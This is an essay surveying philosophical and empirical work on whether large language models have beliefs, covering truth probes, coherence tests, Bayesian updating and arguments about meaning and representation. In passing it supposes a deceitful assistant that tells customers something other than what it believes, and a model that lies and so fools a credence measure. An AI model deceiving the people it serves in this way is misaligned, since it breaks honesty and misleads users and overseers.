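Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain success. If a model answers geography questions well but its supposed beliefs about geography are mostly wrong, something else must explain the good answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also appeal to the principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis defended in different versions. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than complex ones, such as monetary policy.

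In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder gives a related reason for using some standard of rationality. Any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and desires, if the combination is strange enough. If Ada needs screws and walks away from the shop at half past five, she may think it is shut, or she may think it is open and want to go home empty-handed. Observers can't choose between these explanations without some idea of what a sensible person would think and want.

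A state that registers whether a sentence sounds cheerful would fail the accuracy test because it would do no better than chance on a list of plain facts and falsehoods. A state that matches the truth only on the sentences a researcher happened to choose is harder to catch. In their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to other researchers' lists, and the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A state that registered only how well "penguins" goes with "fly" would fail in this way, because it would be low for both the false sentence "penguins can fly" and the true sentence "penguins cannot fly".

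Adding negations is easy, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to control for. Researchers need settled facts to label statements as true or false, and settled facts also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these properties instead. These properties diverge from truth on disputed claims, such as the claim that Keynesian economics is broadly correct, but researchers have no agreed answers for labeling those claims.

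### Coherence

Coherence means that the readings fit together as beliefs should. If they are credences, they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 for "the shop closes at six" and 0.7 for "the shop does not close at six". Exactly one of these sentences is true, so the readings should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5.

If Ada had these credences and was willing to bet on them, she would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the shop closes at six, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She would spend $1.50 and get back exactly one dollar, whatever the shop does. With a model, it is hard to tell which credence to attribute. If the reading of 0.8 is right, the negation should get 0.2 and the model is fairly confident that the shop closes at six, but if the reading of 0.7 for the negation is right, the original statement should get only 0.3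 and the model has more confidence that the shop doesn't close then.

Taking 0.25 off each reading gives 0.55 and 0.45, the nearest pair that adds up to 1. The size of this correction is one way to measure how incoherent the readings are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares measured probabilities with the nearest coherent system. It reports that the probabilities are rarely exactly coherent, but most of the corrections are modest. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people's beliefs don't have it either.

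They also want readings to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, so the reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match the one for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also be rich, meaning it should cover logical combinations of sentences. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", and the joint sentence should never get a higher credence than either part.

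These requirements come from standard theories of rational belief, which assign credences to whole systems of propositions. They also let an observer treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the model's credences for the two should still add to 1.

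But coherence alone is too weak a test. A state that tracked what is true in a detective novel set in London could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about which crimes took place in the real city.

### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if it works in the same way whatever the subject, so a researcher can read it by the same method for cities, numbers and medicines. Suppose a high value on some scale means "true" for sentences about shops but "false" for sentences about medicines. The information is there in both cases, but a probe trained on sentences about shops would misclassify every sentence about medicines. Herrmann and Levinstein count these as two different ways of decoding the state, so the representation fails the uniformity condition.

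The reason for including uniformity is largely practical. Researchers have to train and check probes on questions they can answer, but they most want to know what a model believes about questions they can't. A probe trained on opening hours and capital cities can help with those questions only if the model represents truth the same way in both cases.

How uniform a representation looks depends partly on how researchers read it. The authors mention evidence that probes work better at later layers for complex sentences than for simple ones, perhaps because the model evaluates "A" and "B" before it evaluates "A and B". A researcher who looks for one direction at one layer may therefore find little uniformity. If she had a good theory of which layer to use for each sentence, she might read them all reliably, and the authors would then call the representation highly uniform. To meet the condition,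 her method would still have to work across subjects.

They allow that a model which tracks truth differently for each subject has beliefs in some sense, but such a model lacks a single belief-like representation.

### Use

The use condition is met if the model tends to rely on the representation when it works out what to write, as a believer relies on a belief. Information can be present without having this role. An accurate thermometer has no effect on the heating if it isn't connected to the boiler. Similarly, a probe might read the truth of sentences from a state that has no effect on the model's output.

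Researchers can test whether a state guides a model's output by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes too. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state was guiding its advice. In early, simpler experiments on real models, researchers only asked the model whether a statement was true or false.

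Belief is harder to test in this way than grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are" rather than "is", and if a researcher changes its representation of the word from plural to singular, the prediction should switch. With beliefs, the right change in behavior depends on the system's goal. An honest assistant and a deceitful one both do better with a true belief about the closing time, but they tell customers different things.

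### How the conditions compare with the four clauses

The use test corresponds most closely to the guidance clause. But a change in a true-or-false verdict doesn't show that the state guides behavior in a way that depends on the system's goals. A better test would change the parcel agent's belief-like state about the closing time and check whether its bookings change to suit whichever goal it has.

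Coherence is some evidence that a model satisfies the inference clause, but readings can be coherent without any inference. If a statistician filled a lookup table with a probability for every sentence, the numbers could obey all the laws of probability even though no state in the machine ever produced another. To test inference directly, a researcher could change the state for "the shop closes at six" and see whether the state for "the shop is open at half past five" changes too.

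Accuracy and coherence also bear on the content clause, because a state that is accurate and coherent across many varied sentences is more likely to represent that they are true than to register some pattern in the words. But accuracy isn't obviously part of what a belief does. Suppose every shop in town changes its hours while Ada is abroad. When she comes home, her beliefs about the hours are nearly all wrong, but they still determine when she sets out and explain why she keeps finding locked doors.

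Herrmann and Levinstein can accept this, because they require accuracy only on suitable questions and hope to use true beliefs to find false ones. They also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods. They rejected this because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. So accuracy works better as a check on what the probe has found than as part of the definition of belief.

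Uniformity has even less to do with belief's role. If Ada's brain stored closing times in one format and walking distances in another, she would still believe both. Those beliefs have to work together when she plans her departure, but minimal functionalism doesn't require them to share a format. The paper itself calls uniformity a pragmatic requirement.

The largest gap concerns the evidence clause, because the four conditions describe a model's beliefs at one time. A state could do well on all of them and never change when the model receives new evidence. Friedman and Duede raise a related objection, that the conditions may not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a proposition as good enough to act on. Ada may believe that the shop closes at six but plan as if it closed at half past five when she has to get there before it closes. What she accepts changes with the stakes,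 even though her belief should change only with the evidence. An accepted proposition can still guide her actions and fit with her other plans, as a belief can.

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss change over time but leave open which requirements to add. The standard Bayesian rule is that someone who learns E should adopt the credences she previously had on the assumption that E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

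For example, suppose Ada has a credence of 0.75 that the shop closes at six and 0.25 that it closes at five. A customer then tells her he found it shut at half past five, a report that is six times as likely if the shop closes at five. Her odds in favour of six should fall from 3:1 to 3:6, so her credence should fall to one third.

Researchers can check whether a model's credences move in this way. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a coefficient that measures how closely a model's updates correlate with the ones Bayes' theorem prescribes. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still score perfectly, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also examines the size of the updates, using internal readings from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it played repeated games. The updates were about the right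 size in early rounds but too small later on. Tests like these address the evidence clause much more directly than the original four conditions do.

### Whether meeting the conditions is enough

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation "must satisfy" the four conditions to count fruitfully as belief, which makes the conditions necessary for that purpose. They also say that it would make sense to attribute beliefs to models if researchers found an internal representation of truth, which comes close to treating the conditions as sufficient. But they are discussing when it is useful to describe a model as having beliefs, and they don't prove that a model that met the conditions would really have them. They also don't set a threshold for meeting any of the conditions. A model that failed them could still have beliefs on some theories, since Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many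 accounts of belief don't require internal representations of truth.

Mendozza and Søgaard use these four conditions in their experiments, so even with excellent results, the experiments would barely test the evidence clause and only partly test the inference clause.

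## Philosophical arguments on whether states learned from text can be about the world

Minimal functionalism requires a belief to have the right content, and some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a model that has learned only from text cannot have a state with that content. If a probe reads 0.8 from a model's activations for "the shop closes at six", the state behind that reading might represent the shop's hours, or it might only register that "shop", "closes" and "six" often occur together.

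### Predicting words and tracking truth

Given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a language model will very likely continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that the user has really asked which words tend to come next in human writing. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and it sends Frodo Baggins back to "the Shire". One of these answers is a fact about the Moon, another is a line from a nursery rhyme, and the third is about an invented country. Readers care about the difference, but the model does the same thing each time. The argument runs:

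1. A language model learns only to predict which tokens are likely to follow others.
2. A mechanism that only predicts tokens can't be sensitive to whether what they say is true.
3. Nothing has beliefs unless it can distinguish truth from falsehood.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Shanahan means this to apply to the model on its own. He thinks that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. He compares the model to an encyclopaedia, which contains that fact without knowing it. He doesn't think it is a category error to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs. He denies that a simple chatbot does, but he doesn't rule out beliefs in more elaborate systems. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021, calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms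 of words according to how they usually combine, without any reference to meaning.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the second premise in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. An investor may care about nothing except her returns, but she still needs beliefs about which firms will do well. Decision theory makes the point precisely. An agent facing several options picks the one with the highest expected utility:

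EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Here U measures how much she values the result of option a if the world is in state s, and P is her degree of belief that the world is in s. U covers everything she cares about, but she also needs P to find the best option. Similarly, a model that learns only to predict text may predict it better by keeping track of facts. Suppose a story says that a shop closes at six, and a customer arrives at half past six. A model that tracks whether the shop is open will be better at predicting that he finds the door locked.

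Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some goals may not reward true beliefs, citing theoretical work in which evolution favours creatures that misjudge what they stand to gain from others, or that don't learn from their surroundings at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and leave open whether a model's predictions rest on anything that deserves to be called a world model. To find out, they suggest identifying the hidden variables a model uses, as someone predicting coin tosses might use an estimate of the coin's bias, and asking whether those variables could be true or false of anything.

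Shanahan anticipates part of this reply. He grants that training might produce unexpected mechanisms, but he thinks the main problem is that a model has no access to an external reality to check its words against. This objection would stand even if tracking truth were the best way to predict text, because it concerns the model's contact with the world.

### Why false texts might also reward tracking truth

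Much of what people write is false or made up, so a model that always predicted true statements would do badly on a conspiracy theorist's writing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, suggests how training on even this kind of writing could favor a model that separates truth from falsehood. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax may well go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can raise the probability of another falsehood, and so predict the page better.

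They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles, in which annotators had labelled events as having happened or not. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09% were labelled as not having happened. If these labels were spread at random, about 0.04% of pairs of events from the same article would both have one, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is rather weak support, because a true statement can also mention an event that didn't happen, as when a newspaper correctly reports that peace talks never took place.

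Their main evidence comes from an artificial language with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute, much as France has Paris as its capital. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In 99% of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest the experimenters draw both at random. The network is a very small transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer. It learns only to predict the next token, and the examples aren't labelled as true or false.

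If the first attribute is wrong, the second will be random too, so a network that registers the mistake should spread its prediction over all 512 attributes. When there are many attributes, knowing which kind of example it is dealing with improves the network's prediction of the second attribute by an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

where ρ is the proportion of true examples. The gain is a whole bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

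That small gain was enough for the network to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones, though not at first. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them confidently even after a false first statement. A simple linear classifier could separate true examples from false ones using the network's activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the network became less confident of the correct attribute after a false statement. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of the examples were true, and it did not appear at all when every example was true.

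Ravfogel and colleagues explain how this works in a simplified version of the network, where each subject and each attribute has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. By the time the network reaches the second subject, attention has added together what it stores about the first subject x and the attribute y that followed:

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(x\*) + β₁u(y\*) − β₂u(y)

Here e marks a subject and u marks an attribute. The network has memorised y\* as the attribute of x, and x\* as the subject with attribute y. The four coefficients are positive. If the statement is correct, x\* is x and y\* is y, so the terms partly cancel and the squared length of the sum is (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)². If the statement is wrong, nothing cancels and the squared length is α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂². If all four coefficients are 1, the length is 0 for a correct statement and 2 for a wrong one.

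A normalising step then rescales the whole vector, including the network's prediction for the second subject, to a fixed length. After a false statement, the leftover terms take up more of that length than after a true one, so the prediction comes out weaker.

The same two stages appeared when the researchers trained small but more ordinary transformers on pairs of English sentences, in which true sentences were always paired with true ones. They also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. It gave the correct final word of a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted its activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, the probability of the correct word tended to rise.

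So a mechanism that learns only to predict words can be sensitive to truth, at least if truth means agreement with most of the training data. That is all truth can mean in the artificial language, where the "correct" attribute is just the usual one. If nearly every text gave the wrong closing time for the shop, the same process would presumably lead a network to treat the wrong time as true. The authors describe their mechanism as one possible way to learn to separate truth from falsehood, and don't claim that large models learn it this way. Because the artificial language doesn't describe anything, the experiment can't show that a network's states are about a world beyond the text.

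### Symbols without perception or action

Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it could imitate either person. Then one of them invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't connect these words to the world, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. Their argument comes to this:

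1. To represent something, a system needs a suitable connection to it through perception or action.
2. A model trained only on text has never perceived or acted on the things that the text describes.
3. So the model's states don't represent those things.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong intuition about the octopus thought experiment. They reply by examining what connection to the world each of the main philosophical theories of representation requires, and most do not require eyes or hands.

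Informational theories start from cases like smoke, which carries information about fire. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p if p is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Other versions require only that the state makes p more likely. As evidence that models meet this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. Researchers could nevertheless use probes to determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

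Many things carry information, though. The list of moves carries the same information about the board, and a clever enough probe might work out the position from it. Beliefs must also be able to be false, which is a difficulty for any theory on which a state represents only what it makes certain. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* therefore draws on three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the state must carry information about a property, the system must use the state, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

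The philosopher Jerry Fodor likewise held that a representation must affect what a system does, and in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. When the Othello researchers edited the model's internal state for a square, its predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions by combining separately stored facts. But they also report an analysis suggesting that Othello-GPT works out its moves with thousands of narrow rules, and studies that found models that had learned "A is B" but failed on "B is A", or whose internal maps of a city were incoherent. The evidence that models have internal states that affect their output is therefore stronger than the evidence that these states combine as a person's beliefs do.

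Causal theories of representation are the hardest for a text-only model to satisfy, because they hold that what a state represents depends on what causes it. A photograph shows one identical twin rather than the other because that twin stood in front of the camera. Cats cause a person's perception of cats, but only words about cats cause a language model's states. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused people to write those words, so cats still cause the model's states indirectly. They add that a state can represent something that did not cause it. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading and a fall in air pressure causes both.

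The long chain runs from cats through the word "cat" to the model, so why should the model's state represent the animals rather than the word? Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, a finding that Goldstein and Levinstein mention for a different purpose. A state that responds to "cat", "chat" and the Chinese word alike doesn't simply track one string of letters, but it could still track something the three share as words, such as the kinds of context they appear in. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether the state represents the animals.

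Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as the distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples for only some directions, such as north and east, the model could also name the others. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole scheme, so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. It did similarly well with colours, where examples of shades of red helped it match the names of blues to their numerical codes. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite probes that recovered the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. They acknowledge that structure alone can't determine what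 a state represents, because many things have the same structure. A map of five evenly spaced shops on a street would fit any other five evenly spaced shops just as well.

Teleosemantic theories use function to narrow down what a state is about. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved it because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way, by keeping changes that reduce its prediction error. Unlike mutations, these changes aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the difference matters, because both processes make some states count as working properly and others as failing.

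It matters what training selected the states for. Predicting text directly involves only text, unlike catching flies. A teleosemanticist who says that a state has the function of tracking shops must therefore claim that it improved the predictions by tracking shops. Levinstein and Herrmann give this reply to the argument about word statistics. The function might instead come from post-training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that models gain the ability to refer mainly when people rate their answers, because the raters apply a standard of truth that connects the model's words to the world.

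The octopus could also form hypotheses about unseen things that would explain the messages it receives, as scientists do with atoms. Goldstein and Levinstein find some support for this in experiments on transformers trained only on the output sequences of a hidden process. The networks' activations came to represent probabilities for the hidden state of that process. Besides, the argument applies only to models that learn from text alone. GPT-4o and Gemini also process images, and developers have connected some language models to robot arms.

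None of this proves that any model has states about the world, partly because philosophers don't agree on a theory of content. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave out theories on which representation depends on consciousness, so their evidence won't persuade anyone who holds such a theory. But the first premise now looks much less secure. On the theories they survey, a state can be about something the system has never seen or touched, and Othello-GPT's states for the squares of the board are a fairly convincing example.

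### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having any thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. Applied to belief, it gives the following argument:

1. Copies in a library are meaningful only because their authors meant something by the originals.
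2. A language model's text also gets all its meaning from what people have written.
3. So the fact that a model produces meaningful text is no reason to think it has beliefs, desires or intentions.

If this explanation succeeds, it accounts for a model's fluent text without appealing to beliefs. That removes one reason for thinking the model has beliefs, but it doesn't rule them out.

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism against the obvious objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The names get their meaning from earlier uses, and the structure comes from the original sentence. A language model does this on a larger scale. It takes words from its training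 data and arranges them in ways that depend on the data being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

A name that the model invents is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the training data. In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, invents names for its parts, and uses them to describe the picture, so the things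 it names are new as well.

Bibliotechnists might look for a human intention elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources. The first is the people who rated the model's answers during post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that base models, which haven't had this training, could also perform these tasks. The second is the developers. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how likely sentences are, and it seems implausible that its words would have meaning in only one case. The third is the user, who might intend the invented name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. The fourth is the reader, who might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option, but it has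 trouble explaining why a sentence formed by wind in sand is meaningless even though people can read it.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. That would explain the model's answer and predict how it would respond to further questions about Marion Starlight. For an interpretationist, an explanation that works this well is evidence that the model has the intention. So they conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have states such as intentions.

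The increase may be small. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she thinks the invented name raises the probability that the model has beliefs from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is false, she leaves that probability at 0.1. Her overall confidence then goes from

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

to

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

The increase also rests on little data. Lederman and Mahowald give one example from GPT-4 and assume, for the sake of argument, that models can do such things in general.

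They suggest that functionalists can use the same evidence. But a minimal functionalist should be careful, because Blockhead's programmers could also have written a conversation about Marion Starlight. The functionalist needs a single state that links the name to Robespierre and helps produce each later answer about the supposed Marion, including how she died and whom she worked with. The behaviour suggests such a state, but only an examination of the activations could confirm it. If the state exists, the comparison with a library also fails. A library may have the shop's closing time, six o'clock, in one book and the length of the walk, twenty minutes, in another, but nothing in the building combines them.

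### Outputs without intentions

If a photocopier can produce meaningful pages without intending anything, perhaps a language model can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree:

1. A speaker's or writer's words have a literal meaning only if they have the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of those kinds.
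3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could mean countless things in different possible languages. A speaker's intentions help to determine which language she is using. These intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

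They explain the apparent meaning of a model's answers as "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answers, though readers can still learn a great deal this way. They reject the comparison with photocopiers because a copy is meaningful only if the process preserves what the original author meant, and they don't think a language model does that.

The conclusion alone doesn't bear directly on whether a model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. One can doubt that her words mean anything when she says them without doubting that she has beliefs. On minimal functionalism, having beliefs doesn't require meaningful speech, so a dog can believe that the butcher has scraps even though it can't speak.

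The second premise matters much more, because it is about what goes on inside the model. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no implicit beliefs about what words mean and no memories of places or people, and at most has beliefs about which tokens go together. If they are right, the model's states fail the content clause, whatever one thinks about its outputs.

One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That is true of the embedding, but attention then adds information from earlier words, so the running vector at "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. In "A bat is stuck in the window", the only earlier word is "A", which doesn't settle the meaning. Vectors at later positions can draw on more of the sentence. If the model is answering a question about whether any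 mammals can fly, it already has enough context to separate the two senses when it writes "bat".

They also point out that transformers can process proteins or brain scans just as well as text, and that nothing in the vectors marks them as being about language. The electrical pulses of nerve cells aren't labeled as being about sounds or smells either. If brain states can represent particular things because of their causes, structure and use, the lack of a label can't by itself prevent a model's states from doing so.

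Hattiangadi and Schoubye pose a harder challenge. They imagine a language, English\*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its speakers produce texts with exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on these texts would end up with the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning.

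But even people who are internally identical can have beliefs about different things, as Ada and her double each have a belief about their own shop. Similarly, the model trained on English could have states about bats while its twin has states about whatever "bat" refers to in English\*. The example shows that weights alone don't determine what a model's states are about. To conclude that those states are about nothing, one must also assume that a model's history can't contribute to their content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a causal history isn't enough, since effects don't in general represent their causes. A minimal functionalist can agree, because she also requires the state to play the role of a belief.

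Their conclusion about outputs would matter directly for the parcel agent. On the account in *AI Wellbeing*, its beliefs include notes it has written for itself in English, which are outputs of a language model. If outputs are meaningless, the note "the shop closes at six" has no literal meaning that could make it a belief about the shop. Its content would have to come from something else, perhaps the web page that led the agent to write it and the five o'clock booking that followed.

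## Behavioural tests of whether a model's answers hang together

If the content of the parcel agent's note depends partly on the booking that follows it, researchers can learn something about the agent's beliefs by watching what it does. They can look for evidence that a plain chatbot believes what it says by questioning it further. Suppose it has told a user that the hardware shop closes at six. If it believes this, it should agree that the shop shuts its doors at 18:00 and say that a customer who arrives at half past six will not get in. It should keep its answer if a researcher crossly tells it, without giving a reason, that it is wrong, but change it if she pastes in a new notice from the shop's website that gives the closing time as five.

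Under minimal functionalism, good results on all these tests are evidence of a belief, because a single state that responds to evidence and combines with other states would produce them. But they can't establish that the model has such a state, because Block's lookup table would give the same answers, and so might a model that used a different state for each question. Bad results are also hard to interpret. Ada might tell an angry customer that he is right about the closing time just to end the call, without changing her mind.

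### Rewording and entailment

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure how consistent models' answers are. The researchers first trained models with about 100 million parameters to answer factual questions or to judge statements true or false. One test used pairs of questions with the same meaning, such as which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. The models gave the same answer to both questions in 69.5% of pairs from one dataset, but in only 25.8% from another, where they had to complete facts about people.

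In the first dataset, the answers agreed 91.8% of the time when the model's original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. The gap makes sense if many of the wrong answers were guesses. Someone who doesn't know when a shop closes may guess five and later guess six without having contradictory beliefs about it.

Another test measured whether the models' answers were logically consistent with each other. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When the models correctly judged a statement like "a viper is a vertebrate", they were right about the statement that follows from it 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models did this only 16.5% of the time.

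The high score gives little reason to think that the models inferred one thing from another, because a model that ignored all connections between statements could get a similar score. Suppose a model judges every statement separately and gets 85% of true statements right. When it accepts that a viper is a vertebrate, it will also accept that a viper has a brain 85% of the time. When it wrongly denies that a viper has a brain, it will deny that it is a vertebrate only 15% of the time, because that would take a second, unrelated mistake. These figures are very close to the real ones.

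Hase and colleagues also adjusted a model's weights to reverse one answer and recorded which of its other answers changed. If changing answer A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should also change C. This held about 67% of the time for a set of general factual claims and about 24% for the set with the vipers. The researchers saw no reason why particular answers were connected, and concluded that the models had only limited belief-like qualities.

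Models have changed a great deal since 2021. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has roughly 700 times as many parameters, and developers now train assistants to answer questions of every kind. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reviews later work in which large models answered simple factual questions fairly consistently across rewordings and translations, but controversial questions less consistently. It also cites a 2024 test in which even large models did little better than chance at revising their conclusions, sometimes changing them too readily and sometimes failing to make a change that the new information called for. A higher entailment score may not mean that a model's answers hang together better, since a model that has simply learned more separate facts will also get more pairs right.

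### Which models ought to be consistent

A language model that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may be arational, the term Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use in *Are Language Models Rational?* for things to which no standard of consistency applies. A toaster is arational, so it can't be inconsistent. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because the standard applies to her and she falls short of it.

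Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how developers trained it. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness, so something is wrong with it merely because it is false. Imagining has no such standard, so a man who isn't a head chef makes no mistake by imagining that he is one, though he would by believing it. In a base model, the job of every internal state is to help predict text, and a state that does this well is working properly even if it misrepresents the world. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even if their states represent things. Nor is there reason to expect these models to be coherent, because the texts they learn from contradict one another.

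Post-training can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's states may acquire the function of being true, which would make contradictions a fault. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera could have the same effect, as could training it on texts that developers choose because they are true. The paper acknowledges the worry that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

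A minimal functionalist doesn't have to accept this division, because none of her four clauses concerns what a state is for. If a base model had a state that played the role of a belief, she would count it as one. But the division helps us interpret a failed test. A base model that affirms the Moon landing on one page and denies it on the next may be imitating two kinds of writer well. Even an assistant learns from contradictory texts before it learns from raters, so its contradictions could come from either stage. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these two sources by training new models on partly artificial text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in related experiments the models' probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in the text.

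They also offer a way to get a degree of belief out of the probabilities of tokens, which Keeling and Street thought nobody had a good way of doing. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call the total as(p), for assent. Do the same for all the ways of saying no, and call that ds(p), for dissent. The model's credence in p is then

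cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether the shop closes at six. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the various forms of yes, 0.2 to the forms of no, and 0.2 to replies like "I can't check opening hours". Its credence that the shop closes at six is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The calculation leaves out evasive replies, and the result doesn't depend on how the model divides the 0.6 among different ways of saying yes. The method's inventors point out that it would misjudge a model that lies, because it measures only what the model is inclined to say.

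This definition doesn't force the credences for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so researchers can use it to test coherence. The philosopher James Joyce gave a reason why anything that aims at truth should have coherent credences. The incoherent readings from the earlier example were 0.8 for "the shop closes at six" and 0.7 for its negation. Their distance from the truth, measured by adding up the squared errors, is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53 if the shop does close at six and 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73 if it doesn't. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 is closer to the truth in both cases, with totals of about 0.41 and 0.61. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every case.

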